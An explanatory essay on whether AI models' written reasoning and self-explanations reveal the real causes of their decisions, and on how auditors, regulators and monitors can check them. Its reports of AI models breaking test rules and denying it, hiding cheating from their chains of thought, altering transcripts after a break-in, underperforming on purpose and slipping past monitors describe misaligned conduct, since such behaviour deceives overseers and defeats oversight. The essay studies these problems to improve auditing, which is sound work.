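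In a further experiment, Han and colleagues replaced the model's activations from before one candidate with those from before another. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer hardly ever changed. They treat this result as exploratory. Their main attempt to steer the final answer also failed its own check, so they draw no conclusion about what causes the decision.

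They also found a counterexample on MMLU questions, using Qwen3-8B and a probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention, and it was readable before the model had referred to any option. When the model got a question wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the right answer 12%. So the objection applies to only some probe results. It is weak against the forced answers in *Reasoning Theater* and against readings taken before the chain of thought begins, when no candidate answer is about to appear.

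Those early readings need a different control, a classifier that sees only the input text. Mendi and Bent (2026) used one in *Why2Speak*, where Qwen3-8B followed a conversation among several people and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Before the chain, a probe on the activations scored 0.664, on the same scale as above, and the text-only classifier scored 0.631, so the activations contained little sign of a decision beyond what could be predicted from the conversation. After the chain, the probe scored 0.976.

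The late score could simply reflect what the model had just written, so Mendi and Bent also altered the chains. Cutting them short changed many decisions, but replacing the removed text with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, and without any chain the model spoke up almost every time. Much of the effect of cutting therefore came from disrupting the format. The content had a modest effect of its own, since keeping the first half of the real chain brought the decisions closer to those made with the full chain.

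### Task, model and kind of decision

Difficulty explains a good part of these differences. The final answer is available early on recall questions and late on harder science questions, and the puzzles Han and colleagues used belong with the harder questions. Llama-3.1-8B got 51% of the puzzles right with written reasoning and did no better than chance without it. But Han and colleagues changed the model, the probe and the task together, so they can't tell which change made the final answer readable on MMLU.

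How difficult a question is depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues compared five sizes of DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU. In the largest, with 671 billion parameters, the answer was readable near the start of the chain. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. The three sizes between 7 and 32 billion hardly differed. As models improve, we should therefore expect more of their chains to report answers the models already have. However, Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and whether it mentions a hint.

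The kind of decision also matters, even when two decisions have the same form. Two studies used models of similar size and examined choices between acting and not acting, one about calling a tool and the other about joining a conversation. Only the choice about calling a tool could be read before the chain of thought began. This may be because recognising that a request matches a tool is easier than judging whether a remark would be welcome.

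Training can also change when a model makes its decision. When Mendi and Bent trained Qwen3-8B to output its choice directly, a probe could read the choice from the prompt almost perfectly, with a score of 0.997. The trained model made better decisions than the original model did with a chain of thought, but it gave no reasons. When they let the trained model write a chain of thought, its decisions got worse.

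### Reasons for value judgements

A model may be able to decide whether a lie was justified, or which of two applicants deserves an interview, in a single pass, without using the reasons it writes. Such questions also often have no agreed right answer, in which case we can't measure how much each step of the written reasoning improves the chance of reaching it.

Models' moral explanations sound alike, which is one reason to suspect that models don't use them to reach decisions. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) uses the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, in which the highest, "post-conventional" stage appeals to general principles instead of rules or other people's approval. It finds that models consistently use post-conventional language, even when they differ about which principles apply, and suggests that they may have learnt this style in training without reasoning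 that way. This is plausible, but a uniform style isn't enough to show it, since a doctor may explain every diagnosis in the same textbook phrases and still have based each one on the clinical findings.

The position of the verdict in the text doesn't show whether the written reasoning produced it, either. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses "early commitment" to describe a model taking a side in the first third of its analysis, before it has properly considered the other. This is a useful warning sign, but a model that presents both sides first may have reached its verdict just as early, like the models that kept writing about MMLU questions they could already answer.

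The best evidence that moral reasoning can affect a choice comes from *Principled Under Pressure* (2026). Models in its experiment sometimes acted against their own moral judgement of a situation. When they first had to think about what was at stake, their actions moved closer to that judgement. They moved more than after a non-moral task of the same length, so the extra text and computation can't explain the whole effect. The effect was proportionally larger in Llama-3.1 than in OLMo-3, which finished its reasoning within the limit only 8% of the time. In OLMo-3, naming the relevant norm alone accounted for about a third of the effect, so deliberation may have worked partly by reminding the model of a rule.

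This shows that writing about morality can change what a model does. It doesn't show whether a particular explanation contains the grounds for a particular verdict, and the most useful way to test that is to change the case and compare the verdicts. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this for hiring decisions in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They gave 14 models pairs of applications with names that suggest different races, using 24,024 paired job postings per model. They found that the direction of the bias had reversed between older and newer models. Only one model favoured White-sounding names, and it also favoured male names.

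A paired test like this shows that the name affected the decisions, whatever reasons a model gives. To test the reasons as well, an auditor can look at the pairs in which the choice changed and check whether either explanation mentions the name. Few explanations are likely to say that an applicant's name counted against her. They might instead praise one applicant's "leadership" and question the other's "fit", even though their careers are identical. The name could then have acted through the written reasons, by changing which qualities the model looked for, as Zaman and Srivastava's experiments suggest. Intervening on the model's activations can help when the explanations don't mention the name, and Karvonen and Marks (2025) used such interventions to reduce racial and gender bias.

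The hospital could run the same test if its model had to choose which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed. It would swap the patients' ages, leave the rest of the notes unchanged, and run the model many times on both versions. If the model regularly chose whichever patient was listed as younger, while its explanations mentioned only "expected benefit", the hospital would know that age had influenced the decisions, which it could not have learnt from any single explanation.

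## What can count as an explanation of a machine's decision

A woman asks her bank for a loan of €15,000. The bank's language model reads her application and refuses it, giving her income of €28,000 a year as the reason. If she asks why, the bank could repeat that reason. It could also tell her what would have changed the outcome, which philosophers call a *counterfactual* explanation. Or it could describe the mechanism, meaning the computation that led from her application to the refusal.

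Suppose the model's decisions match a simple points system, although nobody wrote one. An application needs 60 points for approval. The woman gets one point for every €1,000 of income, 15 for her repayment record and 10 for her postcode. An address across the river would get her 20 points instead of 10. All the figures for this loan are invented.

| Application | Income | Postcode | Repayment record | Total | Decision |
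|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 28 | 10 | 15 | 53 | Refused |
| With an income of €35,000 | 35 | 10 | 15 | 60 | Approved |
| With an address across the river | 28 | 20 | 15 | 63 | Approved |

Income is a sound reason for the refusal. People on lower incomes have more trouble repaying a large loan, the model did take income into account, and the applicant would have got the loan if she had earned another €7,000 a year. But she would also have got it on the same income with a different postcode. A reviewer who checks the stated reason will agree that €28,000 isn't much for a loan of this size, but will learn nothing about the postcode. The applicant may look for a second job when she has grounds for a complaint, because postcodes often indicate ethnicity.

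Counterfactuals can mislead her in the same way. She would also have got the loan with €3,000 more income and a repayment record worth 19 points, or with many other combinations. The bank chooses which to mention, and it can mislead her by mentioning only income without saying anything false.

A counterfactual also doesn't show how the postcode affected the score. The model may have associated it with flooding, which can ruin a borrower, or with the ethnic group that most of its residents belong to. Either association could have lowered the applicant's score by the same ten points. To find out which one did, someone would have to change the model's activations, as Anthropic's researchers did when they replaced "spider" with "ant". A complete description of the mechanism would be no use to the applicant, since it would consist of billions of multiplications.

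### How well people explain their own choices

A loan officer would also have given her a reason, and it might have been no more complete than the model's. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes the best-known evidence. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked people which pair was the best quality. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by naming a cause that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would.

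Critics have questioned whether the shoppers were wrong. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) point out that the shoppers tended to look at the stockings from left to right. They may have compared each pair with the one before and kept the later one unless it was worse. In that case they did choose by quality, as they said, and position only determined which pair they saw last. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) objected that such experiments ask people about effects that can be seen only by comparing many participants, which no participant can do. The applicant cannot make such a comparison either, because she has seen only one decision.

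These objections don't apply to *choice blindness*, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated in 2005. The researchers showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In some trials they secretly swapped it for the other one. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Those features can't have been why they chose the other face. This shows that people can make up a reason without realising it, though not how often they do so when nobody has tricked them.

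Judges have to give written reasons, and some have admitted that they decide first. Joseph Hutcheson, an American federal judge, wrote in 1929 that he would think over a case, wait for a "hunch", and then use the written opinion to justify it. In *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave trial judges in Florida the three-question cognitive reflection test, and the judges averaged 1.23 correct answers.

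Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn (2016) later compared judges' written reasons with what had influenced their decisions. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case, and varied a legally relevant precedent and the defendant's legally irrelevant personal characteristics. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy, and did not mention the defendant's characteristics. The sample was small, but the difference was large and the participants were experienced judges.

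People explain their choices more accurately when they have to say how much each feature of an option mattered to them. In the best result so far, from Adam Morris and colleagues in 2025, the weights people reported had a correlation of about 0.80 with the weights inferred from their choices, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

### How well models explain theirs

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran a similar test on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. To give the models new preferences, they invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights for five features, such as ceiling height. They then trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. Afterwards, they had the models make 50 new choices per character and estimated from these the weights the models were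 using. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each feature.

| What the models reported on | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| New preferences, before learning them | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| New preferences, after learning them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| New preferences, after training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences they already had, before that training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
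| Preferences they already had, after that training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The figures are correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights they used. The models couldn't have guessed the new preferences from common sense, because the preferences were random. They also couldn't have inferred them from their own answers, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation. The researchers trained the models to report accurately using correct reports about some of the characters, and tested their reports of the new preferences on the others. The training also improved reports of preferences the researchers had not instilled, which a bank would care about more.

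Even a correlation of 0.74 leaves about 45% of the variation in the weights unexplained. A model could reach that correlation across 500 features and still be badly wrong about how much weight it gives to postcodes. The experiment also gave the models no incentive to leave anything out, whereas a bank's model may have learnt in training not to give someone's neighbourhood as a reason for refusing them. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, since learning to choose in a certain way may also have taught them to describe themselves as choosing that way.

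One can also judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, in all five model families it tested, a model's own explanations improved such predictions more than another advanced model's explanations did. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave their job. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time there, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. When the researchers gave the employee more education and more time in the job, the two models disagreed. Five other models predicted a model's answer correctly when given its own explanation, and wrongly when given the other model's.

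Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people and language models to predict a model's answers to altered versions of a question. Both predicted more accurately when they had the model's explanation, though the size of the improvement depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

A more direct test is to ask a model which change to its input would reverse its decision, then make the change and run the model again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the changes suggested by larger models worked much more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between model size and success rate. The bank could run this test on the refused loan without having to trust the model. But if the model suggested changing the income to €35,000 and this reversed the refusal, the test would succeed without revealing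 any influence the postcode had on the decision.

Models can also give an insightful account of an error without being any less prone to it. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers told six frontier models that they had misjudged who wrote a text and asked for an explanation. The models blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions. But the model that described its bias most fluently was also the most affected by it. Six models are too few to establish a general pattern, but this is enough to show that a perceptive explanation isn't evidence of good judgement.

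These findings are compatible, because a model could write a useful explanation without access to what caused its decision. The same weights produce the decision and the explanation, so a model that associates short employment with leaving will tend to do so in both. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the explanation comes from a further computation, which may never use the representation that drove the decision. Claude's mistaken account of how it had added 36 and 59 is an example. If an explanation leaves out a known influence, such as a hint, the text alone can't show whether the model used that influence in writing the explanation. The model's statement about income therefore gives the bank a reasonable first guess about the cause, which the bank still needs to test.

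### A double standard for machines?

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that if judges and shoppers can't reliably explain their choices, it may be unfair to expect more from a machine. They think people demand too much of algorithms partly because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Psychologists have since found some support for this. According to Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people worry less about human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand them.

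In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill gives the double standard argument two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. The evidence about people gives the first premise a good deal of support. Hill objects that the worry is about machines being opaque in a very different way from people, not about the amount of transparency. We have much more experience of how loan officers go wrong than of how language models do.

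In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Three differences between the bank's model and a loan officer could justify holding the model to the higher standard.

The most obvious difference between a loan officer's decisions and a model's is scale. A loan officer who distrusts a postcode harms only the applicants she sees, and they can try another branch. If every branch uses a model that penalises that postcode, they will all refuse those applicants for the same reason, and so may other banks that use the model.

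The bank can also question, discipline or dismiss a loan officer, and she knows this when she makes her decisions. None of this works in the same way on a model. This difference is a good reason to hold the bank responsible, but it supports demanding explanations only indirectly, because the bank can't account for decisions it doesn't understand.

The most convincing difference is that a model is much easier to test than a person. The bank can submit the same application a thousand times with only the postcode changed, but a loan officer would remember the application the second time. A defender of Zerilli and colleagues could reply that machines are therefore already more transparent than people, but this is true only if somebody runs the tests. It is not unfair to require tests of a bank that can run them cheaply, even if nobody could require the same of a person.

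The philosopher Alex John London raises a different doubt about the demand for explanations in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and it's still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible medical theories have also led to harmful treatments. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is as patchy as it is in medicine, a method's demonstrated accuracy can matter more than whether anyone can explain it.

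This works well for the hospital's diagnosis of meningitis, which a laboratory can confirm within days, but less well for the loan. The bank finds out whether the people it lends to repay, but never whether the people it refuses would have, so it can't tell which refusals were mistaken. Accuracy also wouldn't be enough to justify a refusal, because a postcode might predict missed payments quite well and still be an unacceptable reason to refuse someone.

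### The right to an explanation in the EU

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this information has to include. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The firm that made the assessment gave her a score that suggested very good credit and told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that what the firm told her didn't match the real assessment.

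The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The firm couldn't just give her a mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, since neither would be concise and intelligible. It also couldn't use the complexity of the process as an excuse. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

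A bank could comply with this ruling even if its model refused the loan in a single forward pass, because the ruling doesn't require the system to have reasoned. The bank could vary the application, find that income and postcode both matter, and tell the applicant so in two sentences. It probably couldn't comply by sending her only the model's remark about income, because the Court of Justice says she must be able to understand which of her personal data went into the decision, and the postcode was one of them. A long chain of thought wouldn't be enough either if it left out the postcode or had so much detail that she couldn't find the answer.

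Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in decisions that seriously affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. It covers decisions that someone takes on the basis of the system's output, so unlike the GDPR right, it clearly applies when an employee makes the final decision. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, as the trade association Leaseurope notes.

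It's less clear when this right takes effect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the amending law, the AI Omnibus, didn't change that date. The Omnibus doesn't amend Article 86 either, so the right formally applies now. But the text published by the Council of the EU (2026) postpones the rules that classify systems of this kind as high-risk until 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so nobody can use the right. The text also exempts high-risk systems already in use by that date unless their design later changes significantly, though public authorities have a separate deadline. If courts read this literally, a bank that introduces its model in 2026 might not owe anyone an Article 86 explanation for years.

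Article 86 doesn't require the system to have reasoned either. The bank would have to say whether the model decided or only advised, and which factors mattered most. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the explanation should also include the specific data used and how they led to the outcome, so that people can recognise when someone has violated their rights. The applicant could recognise a violation only if she learnt that the model had used her postcode.

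### Adverse-action notices in the United States

American lenders have long had to explain refusals, whether a person or a machine decides. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, either in the notice or on request. *Circular 2023-03* (2023), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), quotes the requirement that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". When it announced its guidance, the CFPB warned lenders against merely ticking reasons on a sample form if those reasons don't tell the applicant what actually counted against her.

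The CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on complex algorithms in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center, and has since archived the 2023 circular. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports that a new circular in May 2026 carried much the same message, that lenders who use complex algorithms remain fully responsible for giving accurate reasons. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the act and the regulation, whatever the status of these circulars.

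The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of finding the principal reasons. One is to see where the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose the woman had applied in the United States, where the average applicant got 32 points for income, 18 for postcode and 16 for repayment record. She would have fallen short by 4 points on income, 8 on postcode and 1 on repayment record. Her postcode would therefore be the main reason, and a notice that mentioned only income would be inaccurate.

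An accurate notice might still not tell her much. According to the commentary, a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the words "area of residence" could be enough. But she would at least know what to complain about, and a regulator would know what to investigate.

A traditional scoring system provides these points directly. A language model does not, so the bank would have to change entries in the application and rerun the model to estimate how much each factor contributed. If the bank copied the model's stated reason into the notice without doing this, the notice would be accurate only by luck.

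## What an auditor can check

An auditor has to examine thousands of decisions, not just one refused loan, to tell how a bank's model treats applicants in general. The auditor also has to judge whether the bank would notice if the model began deciding on improper grounds. The evidence can come from the model's outputs on matched cases, the actions it takes, its chains of thought and its activations.

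| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses | Sense of separation it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs on matched cases | Which inputs change the decisions, and how often | How an input had its effect, and any influence nobody thought to vary | None |
| Actions | What the system did, including things it doesn't report | Why it did them | None |
| Chain of thought | Steps and plans that the model wrote down | Whatever the model can do without writing it down | Serial depth and causal role |
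| Activations | Intermediate results that the model never wrote | Anything the reading method can't recognise | Internal route |

An auditor can compare matched cases or inspect a system's actions without knowing whether the system reasons. Chains of thought are good evidence only if the model needs to write out its steps and then uses them. Activations are useful only if someone can recognise in them how the network reached its decision.

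### Matched cases and actions

Matched cases can expose an influence that a model almost never mentions, even when it couldn't have reached its answer without a chain of thought. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave Qwen3-8B patient records with 22 entries, such as age, sex and hormone levels, and had it choose among ten thyroid conditions. They then removed one entry and compared how often the model still gave the right diagnosis, using samples of up to 1,000 chains. From the two rates they calculated the smallest share of right answers that the entry must have influenced:

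share influenced ≥ (rate with entry − rate without entry) / rate with entry

If a model is right 50% of the time when the record includes the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't, that information influenced at least 10 of every 50 right answers, or 20%.

Bürger and colleagues counted a chain of thought as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis immediately. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. Another language model read the chains and almost never found either entry used in the reasoning. Sex can be a valid medical consideration, so its influence isn't evidence of bias, but an auditor who had only the chains would have missed it.

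For one of the conditions, the researchers inserted the entry for the patient's sex only at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the entry's full effect, so most of its influence must have gone through the written steps rather than being added at the end. Zaman and Srivastava found something similar with hints.

This kind of comparison can't show whether a factor influenced the answer in any single case. In the example with 50 right answers, the auditor knows that the patient's sex influenced at least ten, but not which ones. As *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains, an intervention caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have occurred without it, and nobody can generally identify such outcomes individually. Matched cases also take a lot of computing time when the answers vary from run to run. The experiments by Bürger and colleagues took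 about 5,000 hours on specialised chips, with models of at most 31 billion parameters.

Actions matter more when a model can use tools or change files. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for rule-breaking in its tests of hacking ability, where models must find a hidden string of characters while staying within stated limits. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model analysed sometimes tried to break those limits. The models didn't consistently admit this when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often wrote nothing about the forbidden action in their chains of thought. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for such an action, because it decides when to write a chain. AISI found these attempts with an automated monitor that may have missed others, so it treats its figures as lower bounds.

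A record of a model's actions doesn't show why it broke the rules, and some models may have misunderstood them. OpenAI's report on its safety tests, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), says that many highly destructive actions would be obvious even without any chain of thought. But a model that does badly on a test may lack the ability or be underperforming on purpose, and its actions could look the same either way.

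### The case for reading chains of thought

The main argument for monitoring chains of thought comes from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. It goes roughly like this:

1. A transformer can carry out a long series of dependent steps only by writing some of them down.
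2. Many of the most serious harms, such as sabotage that avoids detection, require long planning.
3. Models learn from human language, so they tend to use words in their chains with the usual meanings.
4. So a reader should be able to see at least part of the reasoning behind such harms.

This argument requires only that an auditor can work out the property they care about from the chain, which need not be faithful in every detail. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain leaves out part of the calculation, but a reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it.

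Korbak and colleagues accept that each step has limits. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and a model that can do more in one forward pass has less need to write its reasoning out. Models often write out reasoning even when they don't strictly need to, which helps a monitor, but training could remove this tendency.

The thyroid experiment shows another gap, between the third step and the fourth. The model needed its chain to reach the diagnosis, but the patient's sex could affect what it wrote without being mentioned. Bürger and colleagues expect a chain to become informative about a property when the model has to spend many forward passes in a row on it. They think an earlier study by Scott Emmons and colleagues, which found nearly perfect monitorability, probably used tasks of this kind. If they are right, chains of thought are better evidence about plans than about biases,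 because a model needs separate steps to plan a deception, while a postcode can slightly influence every step of a decision without any step being about it.

Chains can be very useful for detecting deliberate cheating. 科学なるほど新聞's *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), an article on a Japanese science site, gives figures from a 2025 OpenAI study of coding agents. A monitor given only the agents' actions caught about 60% of one kind of cheating, and a monitor also given their chains caught 95%. But in another task, the researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating. It cheated less but didn't stop, and its chains no longer mentioned the cheating. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model during training for what it wrote in its chains.

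### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. There are three kinds:

- Intervention evaluations add something to the input, such as a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the answer.
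- Process evaluations use tasks with few possible solutions, such as a problem that requires certain theorems, and test whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use something measurable in the output, such as cheating on a coding task, and test whether the monitor can predict it.

The score, g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears (*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, 2026). A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

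Nobody knows which individual answers a hint influenced, so the researchers use the same calculation as in the thyroid example. If a hint raises the share of runs with a certain answer from 20% to 50%, the hint influenced at least 60% of the runs with that answer. If the monitor detects an influence in only 30% of all runs with that answer, the researchers credit it with catching half of the influenced runs.

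OpenAI found that in almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final outputs. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Two large reinforcement learning runs didn't noticeably reduce monitorability. But monitorability scores were very low in a test of whether models adjust their moral judgements to please the user, which again suggests that chains of thought are weaker evidence about subtle influences.

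Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, also helped. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought the model wrote before replying. An auditor can use this method after the fact and limit it to decisions that look suspicious.

These scores can be misleading when the sample is small. OpenAI's intervention tests use 30 runs with the change and 30 without, and a hint that does nothing will still appear to have an effect about half the time. Guan and colleagues found that in one test the model had largely stopped responding to the intervention late in training, so the monitor had almost nothing to detect and monitorability seemed to fall. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether the intervention has a clear effect and the rest to calculate the score.

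OpenAI has released most of the tests, which lets other developers report comparable figures. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses them to compare Beam with another model of similar size. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies them to a model that refines a block of text at once instead of writing one token at a time. That model scored similarly to the ordinary version, perhaps because it still wrote the blocks in order, so each could build on the ones before. The tests cover only some kinds of behaviour, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

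### Signs of decline

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The system card attributes most of the decline in ordinary conditions to Astra's shorter chains, which often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared chains of similar length, but remained in a few tests. Astra's actions and final answers were easier to monitor than Sol's, though some of that difference came from flaws in the tests. OpenAI also found that Astra followed safety and security restrictions more often than Sol.

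In one of the tests, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answer to a health question. Astra's chain gave reasons that seemed independent of the opinion, but its final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. In Young's experiments, models usually acknowledged hints in the chain but not in the answer. An auditor who reads only the chain or only the answer could therefore miss an influence that appears in the other.

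Reading the chain of thought can also make a monitor miss more violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in one AISI simulation, a monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the record of actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain.

Exame cites an OpenAI system card for this comparison and says the card gives neither the number of records nor the reason for the change. The monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was from the same family as the model it monitored, GPT-6 Astra, and AISI warns that such models may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily required AISI to process full chains only with OpenAI's models, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The share of missed violations is also only one of the two things g-mean² measures.

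On average across OpenAI's own tests, monitors that see everything still do much better than monitors that see only actions, so one simulation doesn't justify giving up on reading chains of thought. In that simulation, a persuasive explanation may have led the monitor to pass actions it would otherwise have flagged. An auditor can guard against this by having one monitor judge the actions alone before another reads the chain of thought, and by investigating any case where they disagree.

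AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) says that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the models AISI tests before release.

### Checking a reading of the activations

If models write out less of their reasoning, auditors will need evidence from inside the network. Activations might reveal a plan before the model acts on it, or an unwritten reason for a decision.

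Investigators have had little evidence of this kind so far. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), the blogger James Henry points out that the outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board, and that the report by METR, one of the groups, never mentions activations. METR found that the agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, in small ways. It couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry also quotes Google DeepMind researchers who wrote in December 2025 that most existing methods struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought, so reading the activations might not have settled much.

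An auditor also faces a problem of principle, because nobody has an independent record of how a model reached a decision. Suppose she wants to train a probe to detect when the bank's model relies on ethnicity. She needs examples in which she already knows whether it did. If she takes them from chains of thought that mention ethnicity, she can confirm only that the probe works where reading the chain would have been enough, but she needs it for chains that don't mention ethnicity. If she instead uses applications that mention ethnicity, the probe may simply detect the word.

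She could instead plant the property, as Plunkett and colleagues did when they trained models to have randomly chosen preferences. She would then know the right answer, although a bias learned in ordinary training may look different inside the network. She could also change the activations and see whether the decisions change, as in the experiment that replaced "spider" with "ant". Or she could test whether the probe predicts decisions on new applications better than the application's text and the chain do. OpenAI suggests using its monitorability tests to assess methods that read activations, which would at least score them on the same scale as chains.

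A probe that passes these tests for one task may fail on another. The research programme MATS lists a study in which monitoring methods trained on data from a specific task did well, while ready-made methods and ordinary language model monitors generalised poorly. An auditor therefore has to validate a probe's readings on the kind of decision she is auditing.

Many things influence every decision slightly, and Bürger and colleagues point out that there is no settled definition of which influences count as "key". Even with a perfect reading of the activations, someone would still have to decide how large an effect of a postcode is too large.

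### Whether accountability needs monitoring

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers must not make systems more capable if doing so makes them harder to scrutinize. They start from the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents in 2026.

The danger is clearest when responsibility depends on why something happened. Suppose the bank's model sends a customer's file to the wrong company. It may have misread an address, obeyed an instruction a criminal hid in an email, or learnt in training to finish tasks by any available means. How much blame the bank, the criminal and the developer each bear depends on which explanation is true, and so does the repair. If nobody can find out, the bank and the developer can each blame the other.

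The best reply is that societies have long held organisations to account for processes that nobody could follow. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) discusses cases, such as large bureaucracies, in which the people responsible for a process can't survey its steps in time to act on them. States have responded with specialists and institutions that monitor and audit the results. Schliesser isn't answering O'Keefe and Winter, but one could use his account against them. The law could make the bank pay for any file its model sends to the wrong company, whatever the cause, giving the bank a strong reason to prevent it.

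This works well for harm that somebody notices, but less well for an improper refusal, because the applicant may never learn that it was improper. Schliesser also expects organisations to redesign their procedures around language models and to lose steps that people could survey, including steps in the bureaucracies that manage this kind of opacity. The reply therefore shows that some systems can be accountable without a readable chain of thought. Those systems still need something else that an outsider can check, and what that is depends on the system.

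### What an audit should record

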